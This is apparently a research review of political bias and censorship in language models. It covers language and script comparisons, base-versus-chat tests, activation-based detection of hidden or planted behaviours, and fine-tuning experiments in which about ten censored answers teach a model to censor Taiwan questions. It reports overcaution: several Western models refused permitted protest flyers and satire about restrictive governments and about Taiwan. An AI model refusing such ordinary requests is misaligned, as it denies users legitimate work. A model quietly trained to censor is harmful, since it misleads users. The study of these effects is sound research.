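A cause specific to Chinese culture should not produce the same pattern in other countries. Waight and colleagues therefore chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Sweden. Local media probably supply much of the training text about each country's politics in its national language. The researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, each in English and in the national language.

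Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about China and the United States in the same languages, so a general tendency to be polite in certain languages is an unlikely explanation.

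This evidence is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from freer ones in many other ways. They may be poorer and have less text online. 10 of the 37 countries fell into the two lowest categories of press freedom, so the result depends heavily on a small group. Even so, the study makes it harder to attribute the Chinese results to something unique to China.

The companies have since retired most of the models in the *Nature* paper. According to Good Authority, the researchers repeated their analyses with current models, including GPT-5.5, and the main findings held. The researchers have no evidence that any government has deliberately tried to influence the models.

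### Simplified and Traditional characters

Chinese and English differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as in who writes them, so these effects are hard to separate when comparing a model's answers in the two languages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoids much of this problem by comparing Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, with Traditional Chinese, the main script in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model learns the two scripts from partly different sets of pages.

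Ahmed and colleagues asked seven American models to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including keywords that Chinese platforms block and the names of 500 political prisoners. They used 491 ordinary nouns as a control and repeated each prompt ten times. The answers sometimes differed sharply between Simplified and Traditional characters. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, it described their language, festivals and farming, and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. In Traditional characters, it described mass detention and accused the Chinese government of genocide.

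To measure such differences, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. It also correctly classified 91% of a separate set of news articles from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*. The researchers converted all the models' answers to Simplified characters, then used the classifier to judge whether they resembled censored text.

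On sensitive subjects, answers to Simplified prompts resembled censored text significantly more often for four of the seven models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2. Llama also showed a significant difference on the ordinary nouns, where censorship should not matter. For the two Claude models, answers to Simplified prompts on sensitive subjects resembled censored text less often.

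Ahmed and colleagues also measured how opinionated the answers were, on the theory that censored text is more neutral. Four models were significantly more opinionated in Traditional characters, but two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also differed significantly on the ordinary nouns. The other two, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not, but they had shown no sign of the expected effect in the classifier test. So no model showed the expected effect in both tests without also differing on the nouns.

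This use of the control is rather strict, since a model could show a small difference on nouns and a much larger one on sensitive subjects. A difference-in-differences analysis would be more informative, but Ahmed and colleagues tested the two sets separately and noted which results were significant.

The seven models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified ones (7,850). Most of the difference came from Gemini 1.5 Flash; without it, the totals are 5,443 and 5,185. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, but censorship in mainland China does not easily explain why there were more refusals in Traditional characters. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, so ordinary safety tuning probably caused many of them.

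The two scripts also have different readers. Many people in Taiwan and Hong Kong have strong views of the Chinese government, so Traditional text doesn't show what mainland writers would say if they were free to. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of training text in each script could affect the results, and that Chinese communities abroad use both scripts. The ordinary nouns are a poor check on political culture because people in Taipei and Beijing are likely to disagree about Taiwan's status even if they agree about everyday objects.

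### Western refusals to criticize restrictive governments

Western models do refuse some political requests, as the Oversight Board found when it tested ten models in March 2026. It asked them, in English, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The others were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The Board turned off the hosting companies' additional content filters.

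On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the freer ones. These averages include two DeepSeek models, but leaving them out changes the figures only to about 34% and 16%. The differences between models were much larger:

| Model | Freer places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
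| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Chinese state text is not a good explanation for the Western models' refusals. The requests were in English, and the refusals were not limited to requests about China. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi, all five against the king of Thailand and all five against the king of Cambodia. Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about the two kings.

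The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused. But the models may be cautious because critics of these rulers risk arrest, and American models may be cautious about protests in China for a similar reason. If so, the models would learn of the risk from the corpus, and post-training would teach them to refuse because of it. Grok presumably learned of the same risk but refused none of these requests, which suggests that post-training matters a great deal. The Board concludes that it can't determine the causes from the models' answers.

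Restrictive laws alone don't explain the refusals. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four free places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because so much of what people write about it concerns the dispute with China.

The DeepSeek models stood out for their opinions rather than for their refusals to write critical material, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger gap than either of them. The Board asked for opinions on questions such as whether a leader had done a good job or whether there were good reasons to protest. When DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an opinion about China's leaders or institutions, it was favourable in all 60 cases, and DeepSeek-R1's was favourable in 84% of 56, compared with 3% of 31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% of 60 for Grok 4 Fast. The Board counted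 advice against protesting as favourable, although a model might give it out of concern for the user's safety. That concern cannot explain all of DeepSeek-V3.2's favourable opinions, because some were about leaders' performance and whether to support them.

Waight and colleagues measured how favourable models' answers were, not how often they refused. Their results therefore support the view that training data affects how favourably models portray the state, but don't show that Chinese text makes models refuse. The GPT models in Pan and Xu's study almost never refused.

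### The missing comparison

Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 directly with GPT-4o, which had learned from Chinese text too and was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, still rated DeepSeek's answer as more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese.

Censorship training could explain the remaining difference, but so could more of the same kind of text. DeepSeek may have used much more Chinese text than OpenAI, and it had to choose that text under Chinese rules. The models may also differ more broadly in outlook, since DeepSeek was more favourable to Russia and North Korea, while GPT-4o was more favourable to the United States, Britain and Germany.

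A Western model trained on the same corpus as DeepSeek would help to separate these explanations. If it was just as favourable to China without any political post-training, the corpus would be enough to explain DeepSeek's answers. None of these studies had such a model, and outsiders can't build one without knowing what DeepSeek's corpus contains. They can hold the corpus constant only by comparing models that share pretraining, such as DeepSeek's base and chat models.

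## Comparing base and chat versions of the same model

A chat model starts from the weights of its base model, so the two versions share an architecture, a developer and nearly all of their training text. If only the chat version refuses a question or sides with China, gaps in the Chinese corpus can't be the whole explanation, because the base version has the same gaps.

The difference between the base and chat versions reflects all of post-training, not just censorship training, so researchers need a second comparison, such as the same measurement on the base and chat versions of Western models.

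Base models are also hard to question. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given prompts in the chat format, because it could not interpret the format's special markers. The study had to give the base model plain text and the chat model formatted text, so the two differed in prompt format as well as training. Counting refusals is also unreliable, because a base model that rambles has neither refused nor answered. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by fixing the possible answers and measuring the probability the model assigns to each.

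### Seven pairs of models

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared base and chat versions of models from seven developers to find out whether models acquire national preferences in pretraining or post-training. Three of the developers are Western (Mistral in France, Meta and Google in the United States) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu). All the models are small, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

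The test has 79 short scenarios, each about a dispute between two countries, such as a border skirmish, a cyberattack or a trade threat. The researchers filled in the names from a set of eight countries, which makes 28 pairs. In one scenario, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. Country A blames a navigation error, while country B calls the incursion deliberate. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably, A or B. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to each letter as its next token, rather than using a written answer.

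They then swapped the countries and asked again. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Probability of A | Probability of B | Log-odds for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese aircraft (A), Japan shoots it down (B) | 30% | 70% | ln(30/70) = −0.85 |
| Japanese aircraft (A), China shoots it down (B) | 10% | 90% | ln(90/10) = +2.20 |

The average is about +0.67, or odds of almost 2 to 1 in China's favour. The model gives B the higher probability in both versions, which may reflect a bias toward the country defending its airspace or toward the letter B itself. Averaging removes that bias. A model that gave B 80% both times would score −1.39 and +1.39, which average to zero.

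Bladon and Bent also asked the opposite question, which country acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should now choose the other country. If it chooses China again, it is probably reacting to the wording or the position of the names. The researchers kept only the 31 scenarios in which the two answers named different countries for at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language (English, French and Chinese).

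This filter could favour scenarios that bring out strong preferences, but it doesn't depend on which country a model prefers, so it can't by itself make Qwen look favourable to China. Lowering the threshold to 50% kept 75 scenarios and didn't change the direction of the results, while raising it to 90% kept 18 and slightly increased Qwen's score.

### How far post-training moved each model

These are the Chinese models' scores in English. A positive number means that the model favours China over the other countries.

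| Model | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model did not differ significantly from neutral (p = 0.15), while its chat model strongly favoured China. The shift between them was 3.06 log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 21. The paper's abstract gives a factor of 18, which corresponds to the chat model's final score of 2.91 rather than to the change.

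Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly on China's side. The four models shifted by an average of +1.15, but the average falls to +0.51 without Qwen. Most of the remaining shift comes from GLM, whose base model is unusual, and Baichuan and Yi average only +0.09. The result is therefore strong evidence about one version of Qwen but much weaker evidence about Chinese post-training in general.

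Post-training moved all three Western models away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. The final scores were −2.77 for Mistral, −1.01 for Gemma and −0.96 for Llama 3. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, thus shifted in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country. The p-value is 0.125 on a binomial test, which counts only the directions of the shifts, and 0.032 on a t-test, which also uses their sizes.

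Yi's shift was slightly against China, but less so than any Western model's. All four Chinese models' shifts were therefore more favorable to China than any of the three Western models'. If the developer's country made no difference, this ordering would occur by chance one time in 35.

The Western results do not show that developers make models favour their own countries. Mistral's chat model favoured France only when the researchers asked in French, scoring +0.45 compared with −1.46 in English. Google's Gemma scored even higher on France in French, at +0.57.

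Qwen's and Yi's preferences for China varied with the opposing country, which a single "pro-China" score does not show. Qwen scored above +4 when China faced Japan, the United States or France, but only +1.11 against Venezuela and +0.78 against Indonesia. Yi favoured China only against the United States and, barely, Japan.

The subject of the dispute mattered less, with Qwen averaging +3.10 on politically charged types of scenario, such as disputes over sovereignty or nuclear programmes, and +3.09 on the others. Censorship training should act mainly on restricted subjects, so a preference this broad looks more like a general habit of siding with China. Alibaba might have trained for that habit, or it might have come from the preferences of the people or models that rated answers. The study's title attributes the preference to "the humans", but Bladon and Bent did not examine who the raters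 were, and they acknowledge that it could be a side effect of training for helpfulness or harmlessness.

### Whether the test reads base models correctly

A base model could have a national preference that this test doesn't bring out. Bladon and Bent checked how much probability each model placed on the two letters. Six of the base models placed at least 99% on them, so these models correctly predicted that the next token would be A or B.

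However, a base model can choose a letter without understanding the scenario. If it always chose B, it would score zero after the countries were swapped, the same as a model that understood the scenario but favored neither country. Cases with an obvious answer, such as an unprovoked attack on a hospital ship, would help distinguish the two. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't fully determine whether post-training creates the preference or makes an existing one visible to the test.

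The measurement for Mistral is much less reliable because the scores compare A and B only within the small share of probability that the models placed on those two letters. That share was 0.04% for the base model and 9% for the chat model in English.

Answer formats also caused problems in the chat models. GLM's chat model began every answer with a line break, so the answer letters received almost no probability and GLM seemed to be refusing. When the researchers supplied the line break, GLM answered normally. Yi's chat model often began with an opening bracket, as in "(A)". It scored −0.22 without a correction, which made its post-training look slightly favourable to China. With the bracket supplied, it scored −0.72, which indicated a shift against China. If Bladon and Bent had kept the uncorrected figure, all seven models would have moved in the expected direction and the binomial p-value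 would have been 0.016.

The preferences of GLM's base model among the eight countries varied by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 to 8.9 for the other six base models, and post-training reduced this spread instead of increasing it. Bladon and Bent suspect that the released checkpoint had already been trained on instruction data, and they leave it out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but they kept GLM in the t-test. Without GLM and Mistral, the two families with the most doubtful measurements, the p-value rises from 0.032 to roughly 0.17.

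Other checks support the result for Qwen. In the original test, only the chat prompts began with a sentence about both sides having valid perspectives, but the shift was still more than 3 when the researchers gave that sentence to both versions or to neither. Three other wordings of the question changed the size of Qwen's preference but not its direction. An instruction to be neutral reduced the score on one of the two questions from +3.09 to +1.37 without removing the preference. Qwen even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong (+0.88), over one called Bretherland (−1.03). It can't have learned any facts about these places, so the names alone must have caused the preference.

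The preference was much weaker in written answers. When Bladon and Bent let the models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's choices were almost evenly balanced, averaging +0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1. It tended to choose B whichever country B stood for. In one case it justified China's action and then, with the countries swapped, justified the same action by Indonesia. The probabilities at the final letter still leaned towards China, at +0.84.

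### Why a neutral base model doesn't rule out a corpus effect

The 79 scenarios leave out the subjects on which Chinese models differ most from Western ones, including Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the origins of COVID-19. Each scenario must make sense with the countries swapped, and a question about June 1989 would not make sense with Canada in place of China. The study also includes no DeepSeek model. Bladon and Bent tried DeepSeek-LLM 7B but dropped it because its base version gave nearly the same answers to the two opposite questions.

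The scenarios are also invented, so a model has no account of them to repeat from its corpus. But the corpus does include a great deal about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, and continued pretraining on state media changed Llama 2's answers on those subjects. A base model could be neutral about an imaginary aircraft and still have learned the official account of a real event.

More fundamentally, the corpus and post-training may produce an effect only in combination. Waight and colleagues questioned their versions of Llama 2 only after post-training, so their experiment doesn't show whether state media had a visible effect before it. A base model has learned to continue text by all kinds of writers, some favourable to China and some hostile, so its average preference may be close to zero. Post-training could then make the model write consistently like one of these groups. A researcher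 who subtracted the base score from the chat score would then attribute the whole change to post-training, even though the attitudes came from the corpus.

Researchers could test this by giving a Chinese and a Western base model identical post-training with no political content. If only the Chinese model then gave answers favourable to China, the difference would come from its pretraining.

Bladon and Bent's data are weak evidence of a corpus effect. All seven base models became more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81 log-odds. Seven shifts in the same direction would happen by chance only one time in 64. But the average shift was just 0.32, and the translations may have contributed, because the AI model Claude wrote them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Qwen's base model moved by 0.13, which left it almost exactly neutral in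 Chinese, but its chat model favoured China less in Chinese (+1.92) than in English (+2.91).

Research on domestic politics attributes more of a model's political leanings to pretraining. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 3, whose American developer, Ai2, has published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They asked each version to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, presenting each statement with 72 combinations of wording and instructions and sampling 30 answers to each prompt. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on issues such as welfare and environmental protection, though its answers were weaker and less consistent.

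Ceron and colleagues also had AI models classify samples of the training documents. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the data correlated strongly with the model's answers, at 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model and 0.93 to 0.96 for the later versions. Because there were only eight issues, and the pretraining and post-training data leaned the same way, these correlations can't show how much each stage contributed to the final assistant. But post-training is a poor explanation for the opinions the base model expressed, since that model had not yet gone through it.

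The two studies are compatible. OLMo's corpus contains many real arguments for and against free childcare, and a model can learn from them which side is more common. There is no comparable body of text about whether China or Japan was right in an invented incident.

### Comparing activations instead of answers

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to compare two versions of a model without using their answers. The method compares their activations, the numbers each layer computes as a model processes a prompt. They trained one model, the anchor, to reproduce the activations of another, the suspect, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then measured how much the two models' activations still differed on new prompts.

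The training should remove general differences, such as the suspect's ability to follow the chat format. Behaviour that appears only on a few subjects will remain, because the anchor can't learn it from the ordinary prompts. The new prompts came in 518 groups of ten, including one group on politically sensitive Chinese subjects.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the anchor was the base model and the suspect was the chat model. The paper's appendix on censorship confusingly calls the tested models "base" checkpoints, but it also describes training the base model to reproduce the chat model's activations, and a later appendix names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the suspect. For DeepSeek, the paper names only the base version of DeepSeek-LLM 7B, which predates R1. The researchers presumably paired it with its chat version, but they do not identify the second checkpoint.

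In Qwen, the sensitive Chinese subjects produced the largest mismatch of all 518 groups. It was 3.6 to 5.0 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts, depending on the measure and on which of the paper's two sets of figures is used. The groups also included requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks. If general safety tuning were the cause, those requests should have stood out at least as much.

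As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of Llama 2. Prompts on the Chinese topics produced a smaller mismatch than the average ordinary prompt, so turning a base model into an assistant does not automatically cause the effect. More controls would be useful, especially a recent Western model with more elaborate safety training.

The signal for DeepSeek was weak, at 0.85 standard deviations on one measure and 1.76 on the other. Only the second exceeds the study's threshold of 1.645, and none of the ten highest-ranking groups was relevant to Chinese censorship. Even Qwen's signal is small compared with those from models with a planted hidden behaviour, which ranged from about 7 to 205 on one of the two measures. Political training that affects many subjects a little may be harder to detect this way than a narrow trigger, so a weak signal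 is not good evidence that a model is unrestricted.

The method can locate a difference between the base and chat models but can't show whether Qwen's chat model is about to refuse, give the official account or just answer more carefully. One appendix states with "high confidence" that someone deliberately trained the behaviour into Qwen, but the limitations section retracts this because comparing base and chat models can't establish intent. The Qwen result still strengthens the case that post-training changes how the model processes sensitive Chinese subjects in particular, which Bladon and Bent's scenarios could not test. Other studies have compared activations in more detail, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature in Qwen3 linked to the Chinese government's positions.

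### What goes into a base model

Both studies treat the base model as showing the effects of pretraining alone, but developers' reports show that pretraining now includes much of the training that used to come later. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, write that Alibaba added instruction data covering many tasks to Qwen2's pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models, to improve instruction following.

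Alibaba used its Qwen2 chat models to prepare training data for the next generation, Qwen2.5, whose base model appears in both studies. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), versions of Qwen2-Instruct scored candidate texts for quality and sorted them by subject so that developers could adjust the mix. The largest version also wrote new training text on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Any political restrictions in Qwen2-Instruct could therefore have affected the Qwen2.5 base model. For example, the chat model might have given low scores to pages about a banned subject or left a dissident out of an article it wrote. The report doesn't show that either happened, and filtering for quality doesn't necessarily have a political effect.

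According to *Baichuan 2* (2023), the model's developers strictly filtered the whole pretraining dataset for safety, then added several million web pages from sites representing "positive value domains", such as policy, law and traditional virtues. They also made the model more likely to see these pages during training. *YAYI 2* (2023), a report on another Chinese model, also describes screening pretraining data for compliance and safety.

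Western base models have similar problems. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that research organizations are putting large resources into corpora of AI-rephrased text, and cites work on Kimi, Qwen and xAI's models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. Its cleanest example of a base model is davinci-002, an old OpenAI model.

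If a base model has already learned some political behaviour from text written by an earlier chat model, comparing it with its own chat version will understate the effect of political training and overstate the effect of ordinary Chinese text. This can't explain Qwen's large shift in Bladon and Bent's test, because the base model was neutral there. The problem matters more when a base model gives the official account, because researchers might wrongly attribute that answer to Chinese web pages.

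### Testing base models on censored subjects

Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested the base model Qwen3-8B-Base on some of the subjects missing from Bladon and Bent's scenarios. The test covers 31 facts about subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. For each fact, Sanchez wrote one true sentence and up to three false ones similar to those a censored model might rate as more likely. The model passed if it gave the true sentence a higher probability than every false one.

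| Wording | Passed |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 9 |
| Pointed | 2 of 9 |
| Accusatory | 3 of 8 |
| Provocative | 1 of 5 |

The neutral results show that the base model had learned some of the basic facts. It gave a much higher probability to the sentence about the government deploying troops against protesters in 1989 than to one describing a patriotic celebration that ended peacefully. It also gave a higher probability to the statement that China had detained large numbers of Uyghurs than to the alternative. So if a chat model built on this base denies either event, missing knowledge is a poor explanation.

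Sanchez interprets the failures on stronger wording as suppression of facts the model knows, but the test doesn't establish this, because the facts change along with the tone. The neutral item on Tiananmen is about the deployment of troops, while the provocative one is about the censorship of later discussion. A model could know the first and be unsure of the second. Excluding the neutral items, the base model passed 6 of 22 (27%), close to the 25% expected from choosing at random among four sentences.

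The scoring may also favour short sentences. Each extra token lowers a sentence's probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and Sanchez did not adjust for length. In the provocative Tiananmen example, the true sentence has 15 words and two of the false ones have 12 and 13. Without a Western base model for comparison, the results can't show how many of the failures are related to China.

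Sanchez also questioned a larger chat model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct. Its answer about Tiananmen described the events of 1989 as "complex and sensitive" and included advice to consult reliable historical sources. The contrast with the 8B base model suggests that post-training made Qwen more evasive, but the models differ in size and were tested in different formats. A proper comparison would use the same completion prompts on the base and chat versions of each size, then repeat the test on the base and chat versions of a Western model. It would also match every Chinese fact with an equally obscure fact about another country.

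### Checkpoints between base and chat

Even a perfect comparison of base and chat models would not show which stage of post-training caused the change. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Many then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it generates itself. Any of these stages could introduce political restrictions.

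Ai2 publishes a checkpoint after each stage of OLMo's training, so researchers can see when a behaviour appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options across the training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference stayed flat from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped at DPO. Reinforcement learning then increased it by a smaller amount in one of the two test formats.

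The training stage alone did not predict the result. OLMo 3 32B Think, a version built for step-by-step reasoning, also went through DPO but never acquired the preference, probably because its DPO data compared strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct version's data compared answers to users. If a Chinese model began to refuse political questions after DPO, researchers would likewise need to see the answer pairs to find out why.

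Other behaviours follow different paths:

| Study | Model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) | OLMo 3 7B | Measured bias rose from 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning |
| *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) | OLMo 2 1B | A score for social stereotypes barely moved, from 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 during reinforcement learning |

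The first of these studies also separates the bias into what it calls deep and shallow bias. Deep bias was mostly in place after pretraining, and most of the later growth was in shallow bias. Refusals and state framing could similarly enter the same model at different stages, so researchers should measure them separately at each checkpoint.

This kind of analysis isn't possible for the Chinese models in Bladon and Bent's study, because their developers disclose too little about the training steps between the base and chat versions. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 describes supervised fine-tuning on more than a million examples, then DPO, then a second round of reinforcement learning that rewarded qualities including truthfulness, harmlessness and "debiasing". Alibaba released only the base model and the finished assistant, so Qwen's shift of 3.06 log-odds could have come from any of the three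 steps.

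## Adding or removing censorship by fine-tuning

Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves know what that training contained. They can fine-tune two copies of a model on the same examples, add censored answers to one copy's set, and compare the results. The copies share a corpus, a developer and all earlier training, so a systematic difference between them must come from the added answers. Waight and colleagues had this kind of control over pretraining text when they trained Llama 2 on state media, and fine-tuning experiments extend it to post-training.

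### Teaching a model to censor Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues used this design to test how easily distillation could pass R1's censorship to another model. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, and a published set of 1,000 reasoning examples. They fine-tuned a control copy of the model on these examples alone. They fine-tuned six other copies on the same examples plus 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 questions about Taiwan with R1's censored answers, all stock replies without written reasoning.

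The researchers then asked each copy 200 other questions about Taiwan and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the answers were censored. Copies that had received more censored answers censored more often. The paper gives exact rates only for 10 and 30 added answers and shows the rest in a chart. It also reports two variations on the 10-answer run, one with questions on ten different aspects of Taiwan and one with the same standard refusal in place of every stock reply.

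| Added to the 1,000 examples | Censored answers to 200 new Taiwan questions |
|---|---|
| 10 stock replies, chosen at random | 164 (82.0%) |
| 10 stock replies on different aspects of Taiwan | 169 (84.5%) |
| 10 identical refusals | 197 (98.5%) |
| 30 stock replies, chosen at random | 191 (95.5%) |

Ten answers, about 1% of the training set, were enough to make the model censor most questions on the subject. The gap between random and varied questions could be due to chance. The rate for refusals is higher by too much to be explained by the choice of test questions, and Naseh and colleagues suggest the reason is that a single fixed sentence is easier to learn. But each figure appears to come from one training run, and ten other examples might have given a different rate.

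The added answers had no consistent effect on reasoning ability. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the control scored 84.6% and the other six copies scored between 80.0% and 82.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the control scored 41.9% and the others scored between 41.9% and 46.0%. A model can censor one subject heavily and remain about as capable on others, so a good benchmark score is no evidence that a model is free of political censorship training.

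The experiment is also relevant to whether a Western developer could introduce censorship into a model by accident. Aleph Alpha suspects this happened to Nvidia's Nemotron, whose training data included thousands of examples written by Chinese models, though they were a tiny share of the total. Naseh and colleagues' results don't show whether the number or the share matters, because the other 1,000 examples stayed the same, so both rose together.

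### What the model learned from the added answers

Censorship also spread to subjects that the added answers didn't mention. Naseh and colleagues tested 200 questions from ten other categories that R1 censors. The censorship rate on these questions rose with the number of added Taiwan answers, though less than it did on Taiwan questions. On biology, chemistry and physics questions, the models still answered but increasingly skipped their written reasoning.

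The science result shows that the models learned from the same examples both to give a stock reply and to leave out their reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to a stock reply. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) made a DeepSeek model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, and it refused only three.

It is less clear which questions the models learned to answer with stock replies. All ten of the other categories were sensitive Chinese subjects, and the only other test was on science. The models may have learned to censor Chinese politics, politics anywhere, or most questions that don't look like reasoning problems. Questions about Scottish independence or the history of Brazil would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

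The control run rules out the 1,000 reasoning examples as the cause, but it contained no extra questions about Taiwan. A copy trained on the same Taiwan questions with accurate answers, also without written reasoning, would have been a closer match because it would differ from the censored copy only in the content of the training answers.

The starting model also limits what the experiment can show about how censorship arises. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a Chinese chat model, and in Bladon and Bent's test it strongly favoured China, while its base version was close to neutral. Ten answers might have been enough because they strengthened a tendency Alibaba's training had already created, or because they matched official phrases in Qwen's Chinese corpus.

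Repeating the fine-tuning on a Western model such as Llama would test this. If Llama also censored about 80% of the Taiwan questions after ten examples, then a few examples would be enough to teach censorship even to a model without Chinese political training or a largely Chinese corpus. If Llama needed a hundred, something in Qwen's earlier training must have made censorship easier to learn. A third run, on Qwen's base model, could then help show whether the cause was the corpus or Alibaba's post-training.

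### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek has already done a looser version of this comparison. It fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1, then released all six. Models with Chinese and American pretraining therefore learned from the same R1 answers. Naseh and colleagues asked each model their 10,030 questions, all of which R1 had censored.

| Distilled model | Censored answers |
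|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.26% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.29% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.30% |
| Llama 8B | 0.25% |
| Llama 70B | 0.15% |

Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, the closest pair in size, did not differ meaningfully, censoring about 29 and 25 answers out of 10,030. Llama 70B had the lowest rate, but it is more than twice the size of the largest Qwen model. The starting models also differed in their earlier training. DeepSeek built the two smallest Qwen versions on models specialized in mathematics, and the 70B version on a Llama that Meta had already turned into an assistant.

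Neither group picked up much censorship, so these near-zero rates are weak evidence on whether Chinese base models pick it up more readily. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples probably contained few censored answers, since ten such answers strongly affected Qwen in the Taiwan experiment. Most of the remaining cases concerned Tiananmen, and Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that the data included a few censored answers on that topic. Ko cites their paper as evidence that R1's censorship transfers to the distilled models, but these figures hardly support that claim.

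The Qwen results are also evidence that R1's stock replies don't come from Chinese training text, since the Qwen models had learned from such text and seldom gave stock replies. But the test counts only refusals and slogans that don't address the question, so a reasoned answer that presented the government's account would have passed.

Rager and colleagues reached a very different result for DeepSeek's 70B Llama version. Their program gets a model to list subjects it avoids, has it write six requests about each, and counts a subject as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time. In their comparison, DeepSeek's version refused every category of sensitive Chinese subjects, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, while Meta's own Llama-3.3-70B refused none.

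The two studies measured different things. Rager and colleagues searched for subjects that cause refusals, so their method can find many forbidden subjects in a model that answers nearly all the questions people normally ask. How each team started the model's reasoning may also matter. In Rager and colleagues' sample, the model skipped its reasoning in 96% of refusals, and Naseh and colleagues found that prompting the original R1 to reason restored a full answer to about 98% of censored questions. If Naseh and colleagues' setup for the distilled models began the reasoning automatically, it would have hidden much of the censorship. An example they print suggests that the setup may have done this, because the example includes the marker that closes the reasoning but not the one that opens it.

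Other research doesn't resolve the conflict. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the full R1 returned an error or an empty response for only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. It also cites a study that found much more censorship in the distilled Qwen models, and suggests that the distilled versions may be stricter. However, the count of 12 excludes stock replies, which are by far the most common form of censorship in Naseh and colleagues' data.

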